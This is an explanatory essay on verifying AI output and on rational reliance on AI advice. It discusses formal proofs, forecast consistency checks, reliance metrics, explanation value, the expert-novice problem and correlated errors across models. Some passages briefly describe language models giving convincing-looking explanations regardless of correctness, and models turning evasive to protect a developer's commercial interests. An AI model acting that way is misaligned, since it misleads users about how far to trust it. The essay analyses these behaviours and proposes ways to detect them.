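In this case, people had written the statement well before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work that added the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. The statement is about a line long and a mathematician can read it, though it depends on definitions elsewhere in the library. It excludes the input 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean must assign it a value. The reviewers confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched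 this statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which makes an unnoticed mistake in the wording less likely.

Readers can also misjudge the scope of a correct statement. Alpöge's files also prove a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for a family called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians have similar conjectures about much wider families, so someone who reads in a headline that the "generalised Riemann hypothesis" is proved can't tell which families the proof covers.

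The check doesn't show why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge wrote that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human yet understood it, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

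Mathematicians may come to understand the proof later. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that within a week, a team had compressed it to about 76,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, reading the original would take five and a half years without sleep, while the compressed version would take about five working weeks. Mathematicians can work through the shorter version, though reading every line is still far from seeing the main idea.

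### What a proof is for

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned against treating such results as the goal. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that AI can solve major problems but calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts could damage this process.

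Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that the standards for understanding, and even for a valid proof, have changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in groups, as they have with this one.

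The disagreement matters less to someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians had proved many theorems that assume the generalised hypothesis. Those that need only the version for Dirichlet L-functions now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone understands why. But a mathematician who wants to solve a related problem needs the ideas in the proof, and a computer's certificate doesn't supply them. Litt and the medallists are right that something is missing, namely explainability, but its absence is no reason to doubt the answer.

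### A certificate that fits in a sentence

A month earlier, Claude had produced an answer that outsiders could both check and understand. Many secure internet connections rely on elliptic curves, mathematical objects that the US government standardised in 2000. Each curve came from a seed, a 160-digit binary number supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency didn't explain how it had chosen the seeds, and some people suspected that it had picked curves with a secret weakness.

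The only explanation of the seeds came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had generated them. He recalled in 2015 that he had made them by scrambling a joke sentence, but he had no record of it. In 2023, after his death, the cryptographer Valsorda offered a reward in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* to anyone who could recover the original sentences. Solinas's account was wrong, although it was credible because he had done the work himself.

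Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how an internal Claude model found the real origin. The model wrote a program that compared the seeds with 34 combinations of random number generators common in the 1990s. It found a clue in several seeds, where certain digits were always zero, as they would be if the numbers came from a standard generator called lrand48. That pattern had about a 1 in 5,810 chance of arising by accident. The model then worked backwards from the seeds to the generator's starting values, which were clock times from 1997 and 1998.

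For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the whole answer fits in a sentence: the seed is the 1,842nd candidate that lrand48 produces when started with a particular time on 16 August 1997. Anyone who runs the generator this way gets all 160 digits of the seed. The match can't be a coincidence, because even a search through every starting value of the generator, with 10,000 candidates for each and all 34 combinations, would have about one chance in 10³³ of matching a given seed by luck. Valsorda reproduced the result, as described in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

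Accepting this certificate takes much less trust than accepting a claim about what the NSA intended. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* explains that the published seed was the first candidate that gave a valid curve, so a sceptic can also confirm that the 1,841 earlier candidates did not. That leaves much less room for deliberate selection, though someone could have repeated the procedure at different times until a curve with a hidden weakness appeared. The origin of one other curve's seed is still unexplained, as are some of the other numbers in the standard. The certificate proves where the seeds came from and makes a back door much less likely, but doesn't rule one out.

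### Advice with no certificate

Forecasts, strategic advice and moral advice have no such certificate. A user can still check parts of the advice, but these checks are usually better at exposing mistakes than at showing that the advice is right.

Events eventually settle most forecasts, but usually after the user has had to act. A single outcome also shows little, because a 70% forecast allows for either result. A record of similar forecasts is more useful but takes time to build. If a perfectly calibrated adviser gives 100 separate forecasts of 70%, between 61 and 79 of them will usually come true. A hundred results are therefore too few to reliably tell this adviser from one whose 70% forecasts come true only 65% of the time.

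Users can test a forecaster's consistency immediately, without knowing the right answer. If a system gives a 30% chance of a recession beginning by June and a 25% chance of one beginning by December, at least one figure is wrong, because the longer period includes the shorter. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that GPT-4 predicted sporting records would get worse and then improve again, although a record can't get worse, and that a strong chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. Newer systems may make fewer such mistakes. But bad advice can also be consistent. A system that gives every yes-or-no event a 50% chance is useless, even though its chances of an event happening and not happening always add up to 100%.

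A small trial is often the best partial check on strategic advice. Suppose a company is considering a plan to enter a new market. Three in ten such plans fail, a failure costs £1 million, and a trial in one city would expose half of the plans that would fail. By the earlier rule for imperfect checks, and ignoring the cost of making another plan, the trial is worth up to 0.3 × 0.5 × £1 million = £150,000. A trial is less useful when the full plan would provoke a reaction that the trial doesn't, such as a price war. Checking the plan's arithmetic and sources costs less, but it can miss omissions, such as a competitor the plan overlooks.

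Moral advice is even harder to check, because no later event settles whether it was right. A user can check the facts it depends on and whether the conclusion follows from the stated principle. They can also change a detail that should make no difference to see whether the advice changes, as Mayne and colleagues did when they swapped the men and the women in GPT-5.2's driving dilemma. A formal proof could show that advice follows from the aim of saving as many years of life as possible. The user would still have to decide whether to accept that aim, and people who understand each other's arguments disagree about it.

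## When following advice is rational: a worked decision

Most advice comes without a certificate, so people have to act on answers that may be wrong. Suppose an AI system assesses two loan applicants with identical records. It gives each a 95% chance of repaying, and its past forecasts have been well calibrated. A loan officer approves both loans. One borrower repays and the other defaults.

By the usual definition, the officer relied on the system appropriately in one case and overrelied on it in the other, although nothing distinguished the two applications. Fok and Weld, who give a version of this example in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance because it depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given the information available at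 the time. By that standard, the officer relied on the system appropriately in both cases.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

The standard theory of rational choice prescribes strategy-graded reliance. A rational person picks the option with the best expected result, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. The best option therefore depends on the stakes as well as on the chance that the advice is right. Suppose the bank earns £1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses £9,000 on a default. Lending to people with a 95% chance of repaying earns an average of £500 per loan. Lending to people with an 85% chance loses an average of £500, so the officer should refuse them even though a forecast that they will repay is probably right.

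Outcome grading can also point to the wrong remedy. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. The person should follow the AI when unsure of an answer. But if they always do, every mistake they make will count as overreliance, which might suggest that they should trust the AI less.

A good reliance score doesn't guarantee good results either. With Fok and Weld's image-sorting AI, whose rationales immediately showed whether an answer was right, one user reached 82% accuracy and the other only 55%. Both accepted the AI's answer exactly when it was right, so outcome grading rates their reliance about equally.

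Some researchers compare people's answers before and after the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two such measures from Schemmer and colleagues: how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one, and how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. Accepting advice that matches one's first answer doesn't improve the score on either measure, but both still depend on whether the answers turned out to be right.

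Over many cases, outcomes remain the best evidence of whether a strategy works. If a third of the borrowers rated at 95% defaulted, the officer would have good reason to stop believing the ratings.

How well a strategy can do depends on the information it uses. Someone who knows only the two track records should always follow the party with the better one, and so can never be more accurate than that party. It helps to know which errors the AI tends to make. If it rarely raises false alarms but often misses problems, it makes sense to accept its alarms and recheck the cases it clears. A person can also use the AI's rationale to decide whether to follow its advice.

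### What a rationale is worth

A rationale helps with a decision only if it could change the choice, so someone who would follow the advice regardless gains nothing by reading it. The rationale must also be more likely to convince when the advice is right than when it is wrong. Otherwise, being convinced is no evidence that the advice is right. Wang and colleagues' field experiment on loan decisions, summarised in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, illustrates the first condition. Human evaluators could add value only where they disagreed with the algorithm, because otherwise the result was the same as using the algorithm alone.

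Suppose an AI answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. A person working alone answers 70% correctly on every kind of question, including those the AI gets wrong. The person reads the AI's rationale for each answer and finds it convincing or unconvincing.

If the rationale convinces the person 90% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, they find it convincing for 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. An answer with a convincing rationale therefore has a 72/90, or 80%, chance of being right. The unconvincing rationales go with 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, which is also 80%. The person already knew the AI was right 80% of the time, so the rationale adds no information about whether the AI is right, and the best policy is to follow the AI every time and score 80%. Someone who answered the ten questions with unconvincing rationales without the AI would get seven right instead of eight.

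Now suppose the person finds the rationale convincing 90% of the time when the AI is right but only 45% of the time when it is wrong. Out of 100 answers, 72 right ones and 9 wrong ones come with convincing rationales, so a convincing rationale raises the chance that the AI is right to 72/81, or about 89%. The other 19 answers include 8 right ones and 11 wrong ones, so an unconvincing rationale lowers the chance to 8/19, or about 42%. Since the person is right 70% of the time, they should answer those 19 questions themselves. They get about 13 of them right, which, added to the 72 from following the AI, makes about 85% correct overall.

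| Rationale convinces when the AI is right / wrong | Chance AI is right if convincing | Chance AI is right if unconvincing | Score from following only convincing advice | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 80% | 80% | 79% | Always follow (80%) |
| 90% / 85% | 81% | 73% | 79.7% | Always follow (80%) |
| 90% / 45% | 89% | 42% | 85.3% | Follow if convincing |
| 90% / 0% | 100% | 29% | 91.6% | Follow if convincing |

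A rationale that convinces the person 85% of the time when the AI is wrong carries some information, but it is worthless here. Even an answer with an unconvincing rationale has a 73% chance of being right, and the person can't do better than that.

More generally, let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's, and let the rationale convince with probability *r* when the AI is right and *w* when it is wrong. Compared with always following the AI, following only convincing advice gains

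(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*h* − *a*(1 − *r*)(1 − *h*).

The first term is the number of AI mistakes that the person corrects, 7.7 per 100 questions when *w* is 45%. The second is the number of right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones, 2.4 per 100. The difference is the gain of 5.3 points. The person also has to weigh this gain against the effort of reading rationales and answering questions independently.

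A modest ability to tell right advice from wrong may not help. With the rates from Xu and colleagues' experiment, 77% for right suggestions and 61% for wrong ones, following only convincing advice in this example would score 79.9%, slightly worse than always following. A rationale can also stop being useful as the AI improves. With the 90% and 45% rates, the gain disappears once the AI is right about 93% of the time. Above that accuracy, the person should follow even unconvincing advice, because overruling it would introduce more errors than it corrected.

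People don't reliably weigh rationales this way. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate.

### When the same questions are hard for both

The calculation assumes that the person is 70% accurate regardless of whether the AI is right or its rationale convinces them. In practice, a rationale may be unconvincing because the question is hard, in which case the person is likely to struggle too. If their accuracy on the 19 questions with unconvincing rationales were 42%, they would get eight right, as the AI does, and the rationale would provide no benefit. If their accuracy on those questions were above 70%, the benefit would be larger than calculated.

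The assumption fails more seriously when people are convinced only by advice they already agree with. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and a person finds a rationale convincing exactly when it supports their own answer. They will be convinced 70% of the time when the AI is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Following only convincing advice means always giving their own answer, so they will score 70%. But those rates look like good discernment, and the formula would predict a score of about 83%. To find out whether a rationale helps, researchers therefore need to know what people would have answered without it.

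### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

A person can fall short of the 85% by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong questions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* measures these losses separately. It defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements with the AI in which they finally choose its answer. It compares their score with those of ideal decision-makers who can choose only between the AI's answer and the person's own.

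- The baseline is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the same party every time. In the example, this means always following the AI and scoring 80%.
- The benchmark is the score of one who chooses case by case, using all the information available. If the rationale is the only such information, this is 85.3%.
- A third ideal decision-maker must follow the AI exactly as often as the actual person did, but picks the best cases for doing so.

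Reliance loss, the gap between the benchmark and the third score, is what the person loses by relying at the wrong rate. Discrimination loss, the gap between the third score and the person's actual score, is what they lose by failing to tell cases apart. The paper divides both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline so that researchers can compare experiments.

In the example, the person and the AI disagree on 38 of 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 24 of these and the person on 14. The table gives four users' losses in percentage points, before that division.

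| How the user treats disagreements | AI's answer chosen | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows convincing advice | 73% | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows | 100% | 80.0% | 5.3 | 0 |
| Follows 90% of the time, at random | 90% | 79.0% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Follows 73% of the time, at random | 73% | 77.3% | 0 | 8.0 |

The last user relies on the AI at exactly the ideal rate but still does worse than someone who accepts all its advice. Adjusting people's overall level of trust can't make up for a failure to tell good advice from bad.

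This distinction changes the explanation for participants' losses in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school logic questions. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, as the researchers suspected. But this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the AI less would have helped them little.

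The size of such losses depends on the benchmark, which is hard to estimate because every logic question is different and nobody can observe how often the AI is right on many copies of the same one. The main estimate assumes that the ideal decision-maker knew the results in the data in advance, which makes the benchmark too high and exaggerates the room for improvement. A more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, led to the same conclusions.

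The framework can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding complementary performance. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgements.

### What people have not already used

A perfect reasoner would often have no use for a rationale. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation computed from the details of a case and the AI's answer adds nothing for a rational decision-maker who already has both, because it can only repeat or blur that information. For example, a perfect reasoner given the number 8,051 would not need to be told that it equals 83 × 97. People benefit from rationales because they can't extract everything from the information they have. They can also benefit when the AI brings in information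 they lack, such as a document it has found, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Guo and colleagues therefore propose estimating how much an explanation could help before testing whether it does. The theoretical value is how much better decisions would be if someone made perfect use of each case's details instead of relying on averages. The human-complementary value is the part people's own decisions don't already capture. If either is small, even an excellent explanation can't help much. The behavioural value is the improvement observed in an experiment.

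They applied these measures to two earlier experiments. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations contained almost no information that their decisions didn't already reflect, and changed their accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without explanations, the explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points, but highlighting random words also raised it by 7. Much of the improvement probably came from people more often following an AI that was more accurate than they were, regardless of which words were highlighted.

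Guo and colleagues also reject Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer. An explanation might instead direct attention to a neglected detail, or warn that the system is unreliable on such cases. The worked example partly supports them, since a rationale that convinces 45% of the time when the AI is wrong verifies very little but still adds 5 points. Fok and Weld, however, treat verifiability as a matter of degree, and could reply that any explanation that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones provides some verification. The disagreement is then partly about what "verify" means, but it still matters to designers, who might otherwise overlook explanations that improve decisions without proving the answer correct.

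A related method measures what one source of information adds to another. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value that a signal *V* adds to a person's decisions *D* as

*R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*),

where *R* is the best expected result that a rational decision-maker could achieve with that information. An accurate AI can have a low value by this measure if it knows only what people know already.

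They tested the idea by asking 421 Americans to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Two AIs had almost the same average error, at 14.3% and 14.5%. One used only facts that participants could interpret, such as living area and year of construction. The other also used two facts that the researchers had disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". The AI with the extra information reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points on average, only slightly more than the other's 6.0. When the screen highlighted the features through which the AI added most to people's own judgements, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. For the AI with the extra information, showing only ordinary scores of each feature's influence did no better than giving no explanation. The researchers had built the task so that this AI had something to add, so the experiment shows that such highlights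 can work but not how often they would.

People may also fail to use the information in an AI's advice. In data on detecting deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and unaided human decisions contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%, less than half of what they could have had by copying the AI. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests designing explanations that draw attention to information the AI has used and people have not.

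### Explanations that reveal a good or bad machine

The worked example assumes that the rationale convinces at fixed rates. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt's *Beyond the Black Box* models a rational person who uses the quality of an explanation to judge the machine, and then decides how hard to think about the case.

The machine is either good, and always right, or poor, and no better than a coin toss. The person doesn't know which, but sees its prediction and an explanation that looks either good or poor. The explanation's apparent quality matches the machine's with probability ξ. When ξ is 50%, the explanation carries no information, and when it is 100%, the explanation reveals which kind of machine this is. Boyacı and colleagues call ξ the level of explainability, although it measures how well explanations signal reliability rather than how well people understand the reasons. The person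 can then act at once or examine the case until greater certainty is no longer worth the mental effort.

Suppose the machine is equally likely to be good or poor, both possible answers start out equally likely, and the person thinks about a case until they are 80% sure. The model's formulas then give these results.

| How often the explanation matches the machine (ξ) | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions | Mental effort (no explanation = 100) |
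|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.3% | 1.7% | 80% | 100 |
| 60% | 18.3% | 1.7% | 80% | 89 |
| 90% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 87.5% | 152 |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 156 |

An uninformative explanation leaves the person 75% sure of the prediction, so they think a little more to reach 80%. When ξ is 60%, a good-looking explanation makes them 80% sure without further thought, which saves effort but doesn't make them more accurate. When ξ is 90%, a good-looking explanation makes them 95% sure and they act at once. A poor-looking one leaves them only 55% sure, so they have to do most of the thinking themselves.

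The general result in *Beyond the Black Box* follows the same pattern. Low levels of explainability only save effort. Higher levels improve accuracy and reduce overreliance, but increase underreliance. Overreliance remains the more common error until explanations reveal the machine's quality perfectly, at which point the two errors are equally common. People most need help when they are short of time, face a complex task and doubt the machine, but high levels of explainability can increase their mental burden in those conditions.

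Underreliance increases because a poor machine is still right half the time. Someone with good reason to doubt it will examine the case, sometimes reach the wrong answer, and overrule a correct prediction. Outcome grading counts this as a failure of reliance, although everyone in the model follows the best strategy available. So a rise in underreliance after a company adds explanations doesn't by itself show that the explanations made people's decisions worse.

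The model assumes that people know how reliably explanations indicate the machine's quality. A language model trained to sound convincing might produce a good-looking explanation every time. A user who believed that ξ was 90% would then act at once on every prediction and be right 75% of the time, compared with 80% if they had seen no explanation.

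## The argument that people cannot judge an adviser more capable than themselves

Using the calculations above requires knowing the numbers in them, especially how often the AI is right. According to an old sceptical argument, people cannot know this about an adviser more capable than themselves. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) traces the problem to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is always blind.

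Applied to AI advice, the argument runs as follows.

1. Following advice is rational only if the recipient has evidence that the adviser is reliable on this question.
2. That evidence must come either from checking the content of the advice or from the adviser's standing.
3. A recipient who is less capable than the adviser cannot check the content.
4. Evidence of standing is either someone else's word, which raises the same problem again, or a record on easier questions, which may not carry over to this one.

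It follows that the less capable recipient has no rational way to decide whether to follow the advice.

### Does following advice require evidence?

Some philosophers think people may believe what others tell them without evidence that those others are reliable. Tyler Burge holds that a listener may accept whatever someone presents as true if the listener understands it and has no stronger reason to doubt it. Richard Foley takes a similar view. This position is attractive partly because hardly anyone has gathered enough evidence to justify everything they have learned from other people.

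Goldman leaves open whether this default right exists, because evidence about the speaker can overturn it anyway. Suppose someone sits in a parked car with their eyes closed and hears a man describe each passing vehicle. They may be entitled to believe him, but not after they open their eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. The right also does not help when two advisers contradict each other, since nobody can be entitled to believe both. Chatbot users know that chatbots make mistakes, and can often get a conflicting answer from another one, so a default right is of little help to them.

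A better objection is that how much evidence a person needs before following advice depends on the stakes. Suppose leaving a bleed around the brain untreated is 1,000 times as bad as wasting a night in hospital. Going to hospital is then worthwhile if the chance of a bleed is above 0.1%. A chatbot's advice to go can therefore be worth following even if the chatbot is often wrong, but its advice to lie down is worth following only if that advice is extremely reliable. The sceptic demands too much evidence for the cautious advice, though not for the reassuring advice.

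### Judging the arguments

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad ways to choose between conflicting experts: judging the issue and judging the experts. It agrees with Goldman that judging the issue is very unpromising, because training gives experts a large advantage over novices. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. Many of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and a novice also struggles to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

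The claim that a less capable recipient cannot check the content is true of the advice about the headache, but it is not true of all advice. Someone who could never have found the factors of a large number can still check them by multiplying, and a simple program can check a formal proof that no person understands.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence for a novice choosing between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Arguments can help even when the novice cannot follow them. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, but warns that it is delicate because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. The legal scholar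 Scott Brewer adds that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay experts well to seem convincing.

Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence of competence when they come from a language model, because models answer this way whether or not they are right. Training on human approval also rewards a convincing manner, much as a market would. An adviser's failure to answer an objection is still useful evidence against its advice, but someone has to be able to raise the objection. Having models debate each other is meant to meet this need.

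### When several models agree

A user who doubts one chatbot can ask another, but agreement between them is good evidence only if they are independent enough. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief, however many followers there are.

Goldman shows this with Bayes's rule. Suppose adviser X believes a claim and adviser Y agrees. The extra weight of Y's agreement is the ratio

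If we already know that X believes the claim, learning that Y agrees should multiply our odds that the claim is true by P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is false).

A blind follower agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the agreement adds no support for the claim. The ratio is also 1 for someone who follows X only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same for X's true and false beliefs. Y's agreement supports the claim only if Y is less likely to agree with X when X is wrong than when X is right.

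Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a follower who chose the guru on good evidence, since a novice can learn something from that choice. This exception hardly applies to language models, which are alike largely because developers train them on overlapping data.

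*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and architectures.

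Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. An error in the answer key would also cause good models to be marked wrong on the same question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares models with people instead. Over 568 forecasting questions, the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3.

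Shared mistakes also limit the value of a vote among models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer to a new question.

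| How the models' mistakes are related | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, with wrong options chosen at random | 98% |
| On independent questions, but with the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong | 96% |
| Both wrong on 15 questions in 100, with the same wrong option 60% of the time | 89% |
| The second model always copies the first | 80% |

The biggest loss comes from both models failing on the same questions, which the 60% figure does not measure. Disagreement is still informative because at least one of the models must be wrong. In the third row, disagreement would expose 11 of the first model's 20 mistakes but also raise 5 false alarms. A user who asks a second chatbot should therefore treat a different answer as a serious warning and the same answer as mild reassurance.

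### Appraisals and interests

A novice can also find out who has examined the adviser. Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement, since examiners award them to people who have mastered what the examiners believe. Test scores and evaluators' reports are the equivalents for AI systems.

These are less useful if the examiner is a language model. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. The judges also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves, because a judge cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. This is a measurable form of the sceptic's problem, and adding judges that make the same mistakes would not solve it.

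An adviser's interests are often easier to discover than its competence. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. A bias that runs through a whole field is harder to notice, because the experts confirm one another. An AI system's bias may be just as hard for a user to see, and the theory of cheap talk shows how important it is to know the size of that bias. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that independent evaluators compare a model's answers to similar questions that differ in whether they affect, say, the developer's commercial interests. If the answers become evasive or rely on very different sources when those interests are involved, the model may be misleading people.

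### Records on questions the novice could not answer

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence about an adviser. But people who cannot answer the questions themselves also seem unable to tell whether the adviser's answers were right. Goldman replies that a statement only experts can assess now may later become one that anyone can check. In 2001, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked. If an adviser keeps finding the right answer among thousands of possibilities, as a doctor does in choosing a medicine, luck is an unlikely explanation.

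So a record can consist of questions that were just as hard when the adviser answered them, rather than easier ones. AI systems are also much easier to test than people. An evaluator can ask a model a thousand questions, which a juror cannot do with an expert witness.

The sceptic is right that an adviser's record on one kind of task may not predict its performance on another. Manrique and colleagues also gave the 15 models questions that needed written answers. The best multiple-choice score was 0.905 out of 1, but no model scored above 0.45 for the factual correctness of its written answers. Only about half of the legal rules that models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or did not exist. The gap is not purely a loss of accuracy, because the two scores measure different things. Internet access, which the models did not have, would probably have helped. Still, the models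 ranked in nearly the same order on both tests (rank correlation 0.94). A lawyer could use the multiple-choice scores to choose a model, but not to decide how far to rely on its written advice.

When a thorough check is possible but takes a lot of work, an evaluator can check a random sample of real cases. For example, a hospital could fully investigate a random sample of a program's diagnoses. The result applies only to the version tested, because an update can change the program's behaviour. Sampling can't help with questions that nobody can ever settle, such as which moral aims to adopt, so the sceptical argument still mostly holds for them.

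### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons when an AI system has a good record and is clearly more reliable than they are. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's view should replace those reasons, a position known as pre-emption. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers pre-emption for AI but defends the total-evidence view, on which people should add the AI's output to their own reasons.

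The main argument for pre-emption is that any compromise with a more reliable adviser risks lowering accuracy. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 60%, with independent errors. They disagree on 42 questions in 100, and the AI is right on 36 of those. If the person overrules the AI in a random third of these disagreements, they will be right 80% of the time, instead of the 90% they would get by always deferring.

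Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would not overrule the AI here either, because the person's disagreement lowers the chance that the AI is right only from 90% to 86%. Their agreement raises it to 93%. The two views therefore give the same answer but can recommend different actions when the stakes are unequal. The bank, for example, earns £1,000 on a repaid loan and loses £9,000 on a default, so it needs a 90% chance of repayment to break even. Suppose half of the applicants would repay, and the AI and the loan officer each judge good and bad applicants equally well. When the AI predicts repayment, pre-emption leaves the bank indifferent between lending and refusing. If the officer's opinion also counts, the bank should lend when the officer agrees, for an average profit of about £310, and refuse when the officer disagrees, avoiding an average loss of about £430.

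Lange makes three objections to pre-emption. An authority may lack information that the person has. For example, someone whose headache followed a fall might not mention the fall to an AI system, assuming that such a successful system had taken everything into account. Pre-emption can also trap people in a community with bad standards, because they have set aside the reasons they would need to question the community. And if the AI returns only a verdict, a person who gives up their own reasons has nothing to replace them with. The last objection applies better to a diagnostic program that returns a label than to a chatbot that returns a page of reasons, though unfaithful reasons may be a poor replacement.

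On Lange's version of the total-evidence view, people should defer to a system with recognised authority unless

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable
- there are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees
- they have reasons of their own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Someone with such a reason can also give it to the system and ask again, as the patient could with the fall. Lange adds that experts who have to watch for these exceptions are less likely to lose their skills.

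When none of this rule's exceptions applies, the person defers, so in everyday use the rule is close to pre-emption. A novice may also be unable to tell when an exception applies. The patient may not know that a fall matters, while someone with a mistaken theory about headaches and the weather may be sure that the AI has overlooked the weather. Because models share mistakes, a second AI system will disagree less often than it should. People who would misuse the exceptions may do better with pre-emption, even though it discards information.

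### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that explanations mostly don't help people who cannot judge an adviser's standing, whether or not anyone can verify the output.

If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor will order a biopsy. Once the result is in, the doctor doesn't need to know that the program relied on the shape of the mole's edge. But nobody can verify that a program has picked the best candidate for a job, because a rejected candidate might have done better. People have to judge the program's criteria instead, and Robbins doubts that they can learn these from software that estimates which features of the input influenced an opaque model. Using such software, he says, is like asking outsiders to work out why a hiring committee chose someone without speaking to the committee. If the software showed that a bank's program had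 used an applicant's race, the bank could reject the decision. But the program is more likely to use a combination of features that nobody would recognise as a stand-in for race.

Robbins denies that these explanations give people ethically important control over decisions, but accepts that they can teach people something. For example, an unexpected feature of cancerous moles could suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test, and an explanation of a chess program's move could help players improve.

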